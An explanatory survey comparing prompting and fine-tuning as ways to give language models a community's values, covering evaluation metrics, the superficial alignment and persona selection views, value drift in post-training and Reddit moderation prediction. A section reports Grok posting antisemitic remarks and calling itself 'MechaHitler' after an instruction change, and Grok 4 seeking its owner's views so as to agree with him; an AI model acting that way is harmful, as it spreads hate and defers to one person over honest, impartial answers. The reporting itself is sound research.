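# Prompting and fine-tuning compared as ways to give a language model a community's values

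## What value specialization means and how it is measured

Large language models make value judgements when they give advice, moderate forums and join group conversations. Without other instructions, a model expresses default values that come from its developer's training and suit some communities better than others. Value specialization means changing a general model so that its judgements and behaviour fit the values of one particular community, such as a country, a congregation, an internet forum or a few friends. Prompting does this by adding material about the community to the text the model reads before it answers, and fine-tuning does it by training the model further on such material. Prompting takes few resources and is easy to undo, while fine-tuning needs data and computing power, so it matters how much more fine-tuning achieves.

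### Four ways to adapt a model

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a test of how well models pick up the habits of a group chat, describes some college friends who respond to bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question instead of emotional support. If one of them wrote that her landlord was keeping her deposit, a friend would ask whether she took photographs when she moved in. A typical AI assistant, replying as a member of the group, would start by saying that it is sorry and that this must be stressful. The friends have a community norm, which is a shared standard of what they approve and disapprove of. The norm is also tacit, meaning that they apply it but have never written it down.

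A system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, could tell the model to suggest a next step and leave out the sympathy. That would probably work, but someone has to notice the norm and put it into words. The more of a group's norms are tacit, the more such a prompt will miss. Some system prompts name a community instead of describing its norms. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) used this one: "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective." Such a prompt relies on what the model has already learned about the community, and the model has learned nothing about these friends.

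In-context examples are worked cases in the prompt for the model to imitate. Here they would be old exchanges in which somebody reported a failed exam or a broken laptop and somebody else replied with a question. Nobody has to state the norm, but the model has to infer it and may infer the wrong one, such as that the group likes short messages. Retrieval automates the choice of examples by searching the whole chat history for the exchanges most similar to the new message, perhaps an earlier quarrel over rent, and putting those in the prompt.

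All of this leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer first adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again, using sample answers and ratings of answers, to make the model helpful and safe. The reflex of sympathy probably comes largely from this stage. Fine-tuning for a community continues this training on the community's own material. After training on several thousand of the friends' exchanges, the model might ask about the photographs without being instructed to, though a small group of friends may not have that many suitable exchanges.

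LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the addition is BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used that rank to train models on opinion polls.

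Some methods fall between prompting and training. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights frozen and put ten learned vectors before each question. These vectors are lists of numbers that take the place of words but don't spell any. An automatic search found them by testing candidates against a survey of national values. The vectors are part of the prompt, but producing them took an optimization run, so the method belongs with training when comparing effort.

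### Predicting, expressing and acting

A model could correctly report that these friends dislike shows of sympathy and then begin its own reply with one. Predicting what a community thinks, expressing its values as one's own and acting on them in a new situation are different abilities, but studies often don't distinguish between them.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction and expression separately. It put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to four models. One prompt asked the model to answer as a person from a given country, and another asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The two prompts should give the same answer to a question of fact, such as whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, because the answer does not depend on who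 is speaking. On questions of value, the results differed. The prediction prompt moved GPT-5.4's answers 0.073 closer to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the role-play prompt only 0.031. So a survey question can test either prediction or expression, depending on how the prompt is worded. It is a poor test of action, because the model does not have to act on the answer it picks.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into everyday situational dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. Ten people chose between the two, and 25 models gave advice in their own words. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and has not checked their work schedule or savings account. All ten people chose waiting over buying the trip, but Grok 4's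 advice was to book it.

The researchers also had the models rate their own agreement with the original statements. Every model's self-ratings fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas that divided the human raters, so that a model could not do well by following an obvious social rule. It tested only default values, and it measured advice rather than action. Values that come from a prompt might be tied more closely to behaviour, but that would need to be shown.

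Winiarek and colleagues came closer to testing how models act. They had models read a group chat in which the other members followed a tacit norm, then write the next message. They discarded every scenario in which a baseline model complied without seeing the norm in use, so a model has to pick up the norm from the chat to score well. On average across eight models, most of the sampled replies fitted the norm in 33% of the 38 scenarios, and in 46% when the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern. These figures are rough, and the screening lowers them by design, so they don't measure how often a model would offend an ordinary group of friends.

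Moderation decisions mostly test prediction. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, asked models whether a comment on the discussion site Reddit would be among the best received in its community. The answer depends on the community. Members of the history forum r/AskHistorians value rigour and a neutral tone, while members of r/2007scape, a video game forum, enjoy jokes and jargon. If a forum lets the model hide or promote comments, the model acts on its predictions, but only in this narrow way.

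Open-ended answers can show expression or action, depending on the question. Another model usually scores them. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge model's decisions and found no mistakes, but it only had to identify which of two options a reply recommended, which is easier than deciding whether a reply fits the spirit of a community.

### Scoring single judgements

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and other users vote on who was in the wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) sorts the verdicts into two kinds by whether they find the poster at fault (alone or along with everyone else). Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the same verdict as the majority.

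It works well where the community agrees. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of such cases, includes one about towing a stranger's car from a crowded residents' car park, where 14 users blamed the car's owner and none blamed the poster. In another, about keeping quiet over a friend's affair, the vote was 8 to 7 in the poster's favour. A model that disagrees with the majority is penalized equally in both cases, although nearly half the voters agree with it in the second.

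Accuracy also misleads when one answer is rare. If a forum values 10 comments in 100, a model that rejects every comment is 90% accurate, but its recall, the share of valued comments it finds, is zero. Precision is the share of the comments a model picks that the forum values. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Goyal and colleagues found that models with a plain prompt missed over 80% of the comments their communities valued, a recall below 20%.

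These scores depend on the model's cutoff between yes and no, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen prized comment higher than a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores three prized comments at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two others at 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. But with a cutoff of 0.7, the model finds only one of the three prized comments. Its ranking roughly matches the community's preferences, but the cutoff is too strict, and a lower one would catch more of the prized comments.

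A model that returns only a label does not rank the comments within each label, so its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of other comments it correctly rejects. In Goyal and colleagues' work, the prompted models returned labels while the best of the trained classifiers returned probabilities, which may make the prompted models look somewhat worse at ranking than they are.

### Scoring the spread of opinion

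Members of a community disagree with each other, and a model can try to reflect that. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) distinguishes steerable pluralism, the ability to faithfully adopt a given perspective on request, from distributional pluralism, giving each answer as often as the population does. If 32% of people oppose government moderation of social media because it threatens free speech, a steerable model can argue their case when a user asks, while a distributionally pluralistic model gives their answer 32% of the time.

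To measure the second ability, researchers compare opinion distributions, the shares of a group's and a model's answers that fall on each option. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compares models with 60 US demographic groups this way. For answers with a natural order, the usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With answers spaced one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. If a group splits 10/40/30/20 over four ordered answers and the model always gives the second, the distance is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 steps.

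| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Running total, group | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Running total, model | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The normalized distance is the sum of the differences divided by the number of steps between the first answer and the last, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Here it is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.27. The model gives the group's most popular answer every time, and a large gap remains. (Where the answers have no order, Wedgwood and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares.)

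Suh and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to accuracy on the top answer because it measures how wrong a model is. If most people say "somewhat likely", a model that says "very likely" is less wrong than one that says "very unlikely". But a model that had no information about the group and spread its answers evenly over the four options would score (0.15 + 0 + 0.05)/3 = 0.07, far better than the one that correctly predicted the most popular answer. A low distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a group's views unless it is also lower than the distance for an even spread. The same problem affects Wedgwood and colleagues' scores, which compare a single answer per question with the whole distribution. Where a country is divided, their models cannot score close to zero, however much information they have about it.

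Raw distances are hard to compare across groups, so it helps to ask what share of the gap a method closes:

share closed = (start − method) / (start − floor)

The floor is the distance between two samples of the same group, since no method can be expected to match the group more closely than that. In a hypothetical example, the starting distance is 0.30 and the floor is 0.05, which leaves a gap of 0.25. A prompt that lowers the distance to 0.20 closes 0.10 of that gap, or 40%, and training that lowers it to 0.10 closes 0.20, or 80%.

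The floor varies by group. Suh and colleagues estimated it by randomly resampling respondents from the same poll a thousand times, and got 0.012 for white Americans and 0.089 for Muslims, a far smaller group in the poll. So a distance of 0.10 would be nearly perfect for Muslims but mediocre for white Americans.

The choice of starting point matters as much. Suh and colleagues start from a prompt that already names the group rather than from the model's default. In the invented example, that would put the starting point at 0.20, and the same training would close 67% of the gap instead of 80%. Both figures are correct, but the 67% measures improvement over a simple prompt, while the 80% measures improvement over the model's default.

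### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing prompting with training requires using the same model, the same information about the community and equal effort on each method. Researchers also have to define the community in advance. Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) point out in *RedditPersona* that studies differ in their data, their evaluation and what they count as a community, which makes results hard to compare. *RedditPersona* groups the same Reddit users in five ways, such as by forum or by who replies to whom, and trains a separate LoRA-style adapter for each.

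Goyal and colleagues report that training works better than prompting. However, their prompts contained at most three labelled comments, while training used up to 4,000 from each community. They also used different models, prompting GPT-4o and its relatives and training much smaller ones. They conclude that the task needs training on the community and not just better prompts, but their evidence cannot show whether the advantage came from changing the weights or from using thousands of examples. Testing this would require comparing training and prompting on a single model, with as many of the same comments in the prompt as will fit.

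Suh and colleagues used the same models for prompting and fine-tuning, but the two methods received unequal information and effort. Fine-tuning drew on 3,229 survey questions, while the prompt with examples included the five most similar to the question being asked. For most of the models, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes before training, but they acknowledge that their prompt format, which required answers in a rigid data notation, may have been under-optimized.

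Researchers can also tune a method on the same survey they use to score it. Masoud and colleagues did this with their learned vectors, which came closer to the target than hand-written examples in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. On the World Values Survey, which they had not used for tuning, the hand-written examples had the lower error in 9 of the 16 combinations.

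## Three views of what prompting can do

There are three views of why a fine-tuned model might match a forum's judgements better than a prompted one. On the selection view, the prompt was poor, and a clearer one would have been enough because the model had already learned what the forum values. On the training view, no prompt would have been enough, because a community's values have to be trained in. On the mixed view, the explanation depends on the community, because prompting and training have different effects. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form. Much of the research behind them is about turning a model into a general assistant, so applying it to communities requires a further inference.

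### The selection view: a prompt is enough

During pretraining, a model predicts the next word in sermons, union newsletters and arguments on gaming forums. It predicts better if it has learned what the writers approve of, so pretraining should teach it the outlooks of many communities. A prompt then only has to indicate which outlook to use.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, the training that makes it a helpful assistant) only teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 questions and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and usually preferred them to those of a similar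 model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The format that Zhou and colleagues taught carried values. They used automatic filters to select answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but picked the Reddit material by hand, because the most popular answers there are often jokes or trolling. So the model learned one community's idea of a good answer. It also learned from only 13 examples to turn down harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though it did worse when the harmful intention was implicit. This is encouraging for anyone who has few examples, but the result came from fine-tuning, not prompting.

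Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no training in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first compared a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the chat model its developer made from it. The chat model's token (a word or piece of a word) was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions in the chat model's answers, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", and words that introduce warnings and refusals.

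They then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all. Other models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with this prompt, while its developer's fine-tuned version scored 4.44. For Llama-2-70B the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7B did slightly better with its developer's fine-tuning than with the prompt.

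The token counts are weaker evidence about values than about knowledge. When only a few tokens differ, a prompt has little to change, but that change may matter a great deal. A single "cannot" at the start of an answer can turn help into a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from it. The college friends' norm about bad news also depends on a few opening words, since a reply that begins "I'm so sorry" has already broken it.

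Later work made URIAL look less impressive. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Averaged over the two turns, all nine scored below the developers' trained versions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the trained GPT-4, and most of that gap came from the second turn. Part of URIAL's success came from the settings for choosing each word. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

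Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples, which studies of communities often don't do. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than they had without examples. One possible reason is that the examples contained only one turn. Adding a second turn raised one model's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but another's only from 5.55 to 5.68. A better prompt therefore closed part of the gap, and how much depended on the model.

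By 2025, *LIMA*'s hypothesis needed to be stated more precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that the earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring that degree by how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, some training data or a LoRA-style addition to the weights, so all three can be compared by the program's length in bits.

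The paper's three pretrained models initially answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one the size of a single image file raised it to 78.4%. Across the paper's tasks, prompts improved scores with the shortest programs, but only modestly. Training on a little data improved them more, and programs that stored added weights scored highest. On this account, alignment can be superficial up to a certain level of performance but not beyond it. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and the relation between program length and performance could be very different for a community's values.

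Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea from formats to characters. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. More formally, they describe pretraining as producing a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example raises the probability of the personas that would have given its answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it again.

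Their evidence includes odd generalizations. After researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. That makes sense if training made a 19th-century persona more likely. Marks and colleagues also cite work finding that training, system prompts and in-context examples can all shift a model along the same internal directions for character traits. If so, prompting and training are two ways of selecting the same persona.

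Marks and colleagues don't claim that prompts are enough. They think the strictest reading, that fine-tuning only conditions the model as a prompt would, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also recommend adding text about unusual character traits to the training data, because a model can't easily adopt a character that rarely appears in that data.

### Selection as arithmetic

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put selection into numbers using Bayes' rule. A model starts with some probability for an outlook, and each in-context example multiplies the odds by how much better that outlook explains the example than the alternatives do. If each example favours a community's outlook by 3 to 1 and the examples are independent, then

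odds after n examples = starting odds × 3^n

Suppose the outlook's probability starts at 2% (odds of 1 to 49). Four examples multiply the odds by 81, giving 81 to 49, or about 62%. If the probability starts at 0.01% (odds of 1 to 9,999), the same four examples raise it to only about 0.8%.

| Examples | Starting at 2% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.8% |
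| 6 | 94% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86% |

The rare outlook still passes 50% at the ninth example. Training can help by raising its starting share. An increase from 0.01% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 204, which has about the same effect as five more examples. An outlook that starts at exactly zero stays there, however many examples the prompt contains. But defenders of the selection view can reply that most unfamiliar communities are new combinations of familiar traits. A model's training data describes plenty of practical people, and plenty who dislike shows of sympathy, even if it contains nothing written by these particular friends.

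Real examples are not independent, and Bigelow and colleagues found that each new one counts for less than the one before. They replace the simple count with a power of it:

log odds after N examples = log starting odds + c × N^(1−α)

Here c is the weight of the first example and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later examples lose value. For illustration, if α were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the outlook that started at 2% would reach 16% instead of 62%. The outlook that started at 0.01% would need 71 examples to pass 50%, instead of nine.

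They tested the formula on a Llama chat model with five personas, including a narcissist and somebody who thinks life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, with the persona's answers. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. As examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A study that stops at three examples may therefore cover only the first slow part and underestimate what a prompt can do.

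The chat model gave these outlooks low probability, so the result also suggests that examples can overcome defaults. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers chose personas for which they expected nearly perfect answers within 128 examples, and because agreeing with a bleak statement is much easier than judging which joke a forum will like.

Prompts also have practical advantages. They are cheap, people can read them, and a group can revise one in an afternoon. If members object to how the model treats newcomers, they can find the sentence responsible, but they could not find the responsible weights among billions. Groups that use a model through a company's website or programming interface often have no access to the weights at all. Lin and colleagues add that prompting leaves the model's knowledge intact. In one example, a fine-tuned Mistral model wrongly denied that Facebook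 had changed its company name, while the prompted base model got it right. These are reasons to try a prompt first, even if training matched communities better.

### The training view: values have to be trained in

The training view starts from tacit norms, which written instructions tend to miss. In-context examples can convey them, but the assumption that each example favours the right norm by 3 to 1 is generous. An old exchange between the college friends may fit "ask a diagnostic question" only slightly better than "keep it short". If each exchange favours the right norm by 1.1 to 1, it takes 47 of them to provide as much evidence as the four examples above, even if they lose no value as they accumulate, and a community may have hundreds of norms to convey.

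Fine-tuning can also use thousands of cases, as it did in Goyal and colleagues' study, while a prompt has room for fewer. This is becoming a weaker argument for fine-tuning, because models can now read much longer prompts than they could in 2023. But the extra room may not help, since Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of extra examples levelled off after 10 to 30. They were testing general instruction following, however, and they note that many more examples are clearly useful in tasks such as classification, which includes deciding whether to remove a comment.

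The other argument is that a chat model already has values before it is given a community's prompt. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how these default values arise. They post-trained four base models and, at intervals, asked them 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, teaches the model to imitate sample answers. This stage changed the models' stances quickly. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with an earlier chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written answers, its probability of giving a supportive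 answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, since 72.3% of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can acquire default values that nobody meant to give it.

The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Training on standard data hardly changed the models' stances, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in style and not in values. Bhatia and colleagues then generated pairs with opposite stances, and the effect depended on the algorithm. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way, but when the preferred answers opposed immigration, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO, which penalizes departures from the starting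 model, had almost no effect in either direction. So a model's defaults can limit the effect of further training as well as of prompts. A community that collects members' ratings of answers may get little from training on them unless the rated answers differ in values.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for two commercial models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on safety tests. The paper doesn't extend the finding to other model families. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, found that deleting the sample answers that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. Developers can easily give a model a default by accident and may then have trouble removing it.

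*Value Drifts* measured only the defaults, so none of this shows that defaults resist prompts. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing that in *Spectrum Tuning*. They gave models a description and some examples of varied data, including one person's answers to a survey, and had them predict the next answer. In 76 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. They suggest that post-training may give models strong expectations that the examples fail to override.

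Post-training can lower a model's accuracy only slightly while making it far more confident. When a Gemma model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, post-training lowered its accuracy from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, from 1.50 to 4.10. This overconfidence matters a lot when the goal is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a group.

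Sorensen and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to train base models on tasks in which the right answer varies from person to person. The resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new tasks. So the resistance comes from how developers usually post-train models and is not a fixed limit of prompting. In practice, this mostly supports the training view for now, since communities usually use post-trained models.

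### The mixed view: each method has its own work

The community that starts at 2% might be a large church with a published catechism and centuries of commentary, and the one that starts at 0.01% might be the college friends. Four examples are enough for the church but far too few for the friends. On the mixed view, studies of prompting disagree because prompts are enough for values that people have written down and discussed widely, while other values require training.

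Sorensen and colleagues make a related distinction between using examples in a prompt to call up an ability the model already has and using them to give it new information that should override what it expects. On eight tests of general ability, which involve the first use, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2, so post-training mostly harmed the second use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also treat prompts and training as complements, with prompts best when very little information has to be added. Their measure suggests a more precise version of the mixed view, in which a community gains more from training when its outlook adds more information to what the model has already learned.

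The view does not distinguish between a community having written down its values and a model having learned them from public text. A small congregation may have written down all its rules even though nobody outside has discussed them, and those rules can go into the prompt. A gaming forum may have millions of public comments but no written account of its humour, and naming the forum might be enough to get the model to use what it learned from those comments. Training is most clearly useful for a community that has neither a written account nor public text, such as the college friends.

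The mixed view is also easy to defend against any result. If prompting fails, its defenders can say afterwards that the training text must have represented the community poorly. To prevent this, researchers would have to rate in advance how well each community is represented, perhaps by how much public text it has produced or how well the model describes its norms when asked. They could then test the mixed view's prediction that training has a larger advantage over prompting for communities with lower ratings.

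### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact reported that xAI had changed Grok's published system prompt over the preceding July 4 weekend. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, though Fortune (2025) noted that it required such claims to be substantiated.

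xAI blamed a different change. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. These stayed in place for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported that they led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in words quoted by Wccftech.

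If that is right, a change of instructions altered Grok's expressed values within hours, while its weights stayed the same. Any defaults from its post-training did not prevent this. That counts against a strong form of the training view, which holds that a model's defaults always pull it back.

The episode is much weaker evidence on whether a prompt can make a model match a community closely, since nobody measured Grok against one. Extremist writing is common online, so a model should be able to imitate it under both the selection view and the mixed view. The posts that Grok answered may also have worked as in-context examples, which makes it hard to tell how much of its behavior came from the instructions alone. xAI also had an interest in blaming an instruction rather than its model. PolitiFact points to Grok's training material as well, and an outside expert told Fortune that Grok had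 always leaned further right than other chatbots, so it may have started closer to these views than most models do.

The line about politically incorrect claims is probably not a full explanation either. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found a version of it still in the revised prompt for Grok 4, the model that replaced Grok 3 on July 9. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, because it inferred that it should agree with him or the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. Even a company that can retrain its model may change the prompt instead when it wants a quick fix.

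### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions on five points.

| | Selection view | Training view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of training over prompting, given the same information | Small | Large for most communities | Small for well-documented communities, large for others |
| Effect of better prompts | They remove nearly all of the gap | They help a little, then level off | They remove the gap only for well-documented communities |
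| Transfer to new situations | Prompted values carry over about as well as trained ones | Trained values carry over better | Prompted values carry over where the model already knows the outlook |
| Durability under pressure | Similar, if both start equally strong | Prompted values give way to the defaults | Prompted values last where the outlook is familiar |
| What fine-tuning does | Reveals values the model has already learned | Teaches new ones | Reveals common values and teaches rare ones |

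The size of the gap is the easiest of these to measure but the hardest to interpret, because a large gap fits the training view and, if the prompt was poor, also fits the selection view. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model shows under a given prompt and what better methods can bring out. To tell the two views apart, researchers can keep improving the prompt and see whether the advantage of training shrinks towards zero or levels off above it.

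Evidence that trained values transfer well to new situations would not settle much, because the selection view predicts this too. If training on the names of birds can bring out a whole century's outlook, training on a forum's comments should bring out the forum's outlook in general. A prompted model that imitates its examples well but fails in a slightly different situation would be evidence against the selection view. The second-turn scores that Zhao and colleagues found are a small sign of such a failure, although they measure the quality of an assistant's answers and not its values.

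The arithmetic of selection also predicts how durable an outlook will be. A user who argues against the community's outlook also supplies evidence, and a message that favours the opposite outlook by 3 to 1 cancels one example. It should not matter how the model reached its current position. If prompting brings one copy of a model to 62% and training brings another to the same figure, it should take the same number of contrary messages to move either copy to the opposite outlook. If the trained copy reliably takes more, as some studies of how deeply a model adopts a persona might show, selection can't be the whole explanation.

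The hardest point to test is whether fine-tuning teaches a model a community's values or brings out values it already knew, because a model that knows the values but does not show them looks the same as one that never learned them. If a few dozen examples produce a detailed outlook that goes well beyond what they contain, the model probably had most of it already. Researchers can also build models that hide a known ability behind a password, or compare a model's internal activity before and after training. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both possibilities. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire a new skill. These results may not carry over to values.

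## Predicting what an online community approves or removes

Moderators of online forums remove some comments and members vote others up, which leaves a record of what each community approves and disapproves of. Researchers can ask a model to predict these decisions and compare how well it does when prompted and when fine-tuned.

### Comments that moderators remove

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of this kind. The researchers took 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular Reddit forums. Moderators had removed about half of the comments. For each forum, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three small models on 8,000 comments and kept the other 2,000 for testing. They also tested three larger models, including GPT-4o, without fine-tuning them. The prompt contained the forum's rules, the comment, the comment before it, and a question about whether the comment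 was undesirable.

On average, the trained models agreed with the moderators on 72.5% to 77.9% of the comments, and GPT-4o agreed on 65.8%. Guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o differs from the small models in size as well as training, but Zhan and colleagues also tested the small models before training them. The best of these, Mistral NeMo, averaged 61.3% with the prompt alone and 77.9% after training. The other two started close to chance, but their developers had not trained them to follow instructions, so their scores are weak evidence about prompting.

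| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, prompt only | 61.3% | 27.2% | 81.5% |
| Mistral NeMo, trained | 77.9% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 65.8% | 44.7% | 76.3% |
| Command R+, prompt only | 60.5% | 22.8% | 85.5% |

Training made Mistral flag many more comments. The share it flagged rose from 27% to 78% among comments that moderators had removed, and from about 5% to 22% among those they had kept. Zhan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which large models wrongly flag fewer comments and small trained models miss fewer that moderators removed. That is true of Command R+, but GPT-4o was no more precise than the trained Mistral and missed far more of the removed comments.

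All of these models would be less usable on a real forum than the test set suggests, because moderators there remove perhaps 5% of comments, or 50 in every 1,000. At the rates above, the trained Mistral would flag about 39 of those 50 along with about 208 acceptable comments, and GPT-4o would flag about 22 along with about 124 acceptable ones. Either model could flag comments for moderators to check, but neither should remove comments by itself.

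### How much of the gap is reluctance

An earlier study, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), also found that a prompted model removed too few comments. The study gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit forums. In the median forum, the model's accuracy was 64%, its precision 83% and its recall 40%. About 87% of its mistakes were failures to remove a comment. Adding Reddit's general etiquette to the prompt, or asking the model to think step by step, made little difference in the three forums where the study tested these changes.

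This reluctance varies with the version of the model. Kumar and colleagues found that median recall fell from 63% to 40% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's recall fell from 56% to 45% between May and August 2024. Moderation on a forum that relies on a company's model could therefore become more lenient even if nobody changes the prompt.

If reluctance were the whole problem, a forum could fix it without training by having the model give each comment a score and choosing a lower cutoff. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much that would help. It assumes that the scores of removed and kept comments follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, and the accuracy at the best cutoff on balanced data, are then

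d′ = z(share of removed comments flagged) − z(share of kept comments flagged)

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. GPT-4o flagged 45% of the removed comments and 13% of the kept ones, so d′ is −0.13 + 1.12 = 0.99, and its best accuracy would be about 69% instead of 66%. The same calculation, done forum by forum and averaged, takes the untrained Mistral from 61% to about 68%. So of the 17 points that Mistral gained from training, a better cutoff might have supplied seven. The other ten came from telling the two kinds of comment apart more accurately.

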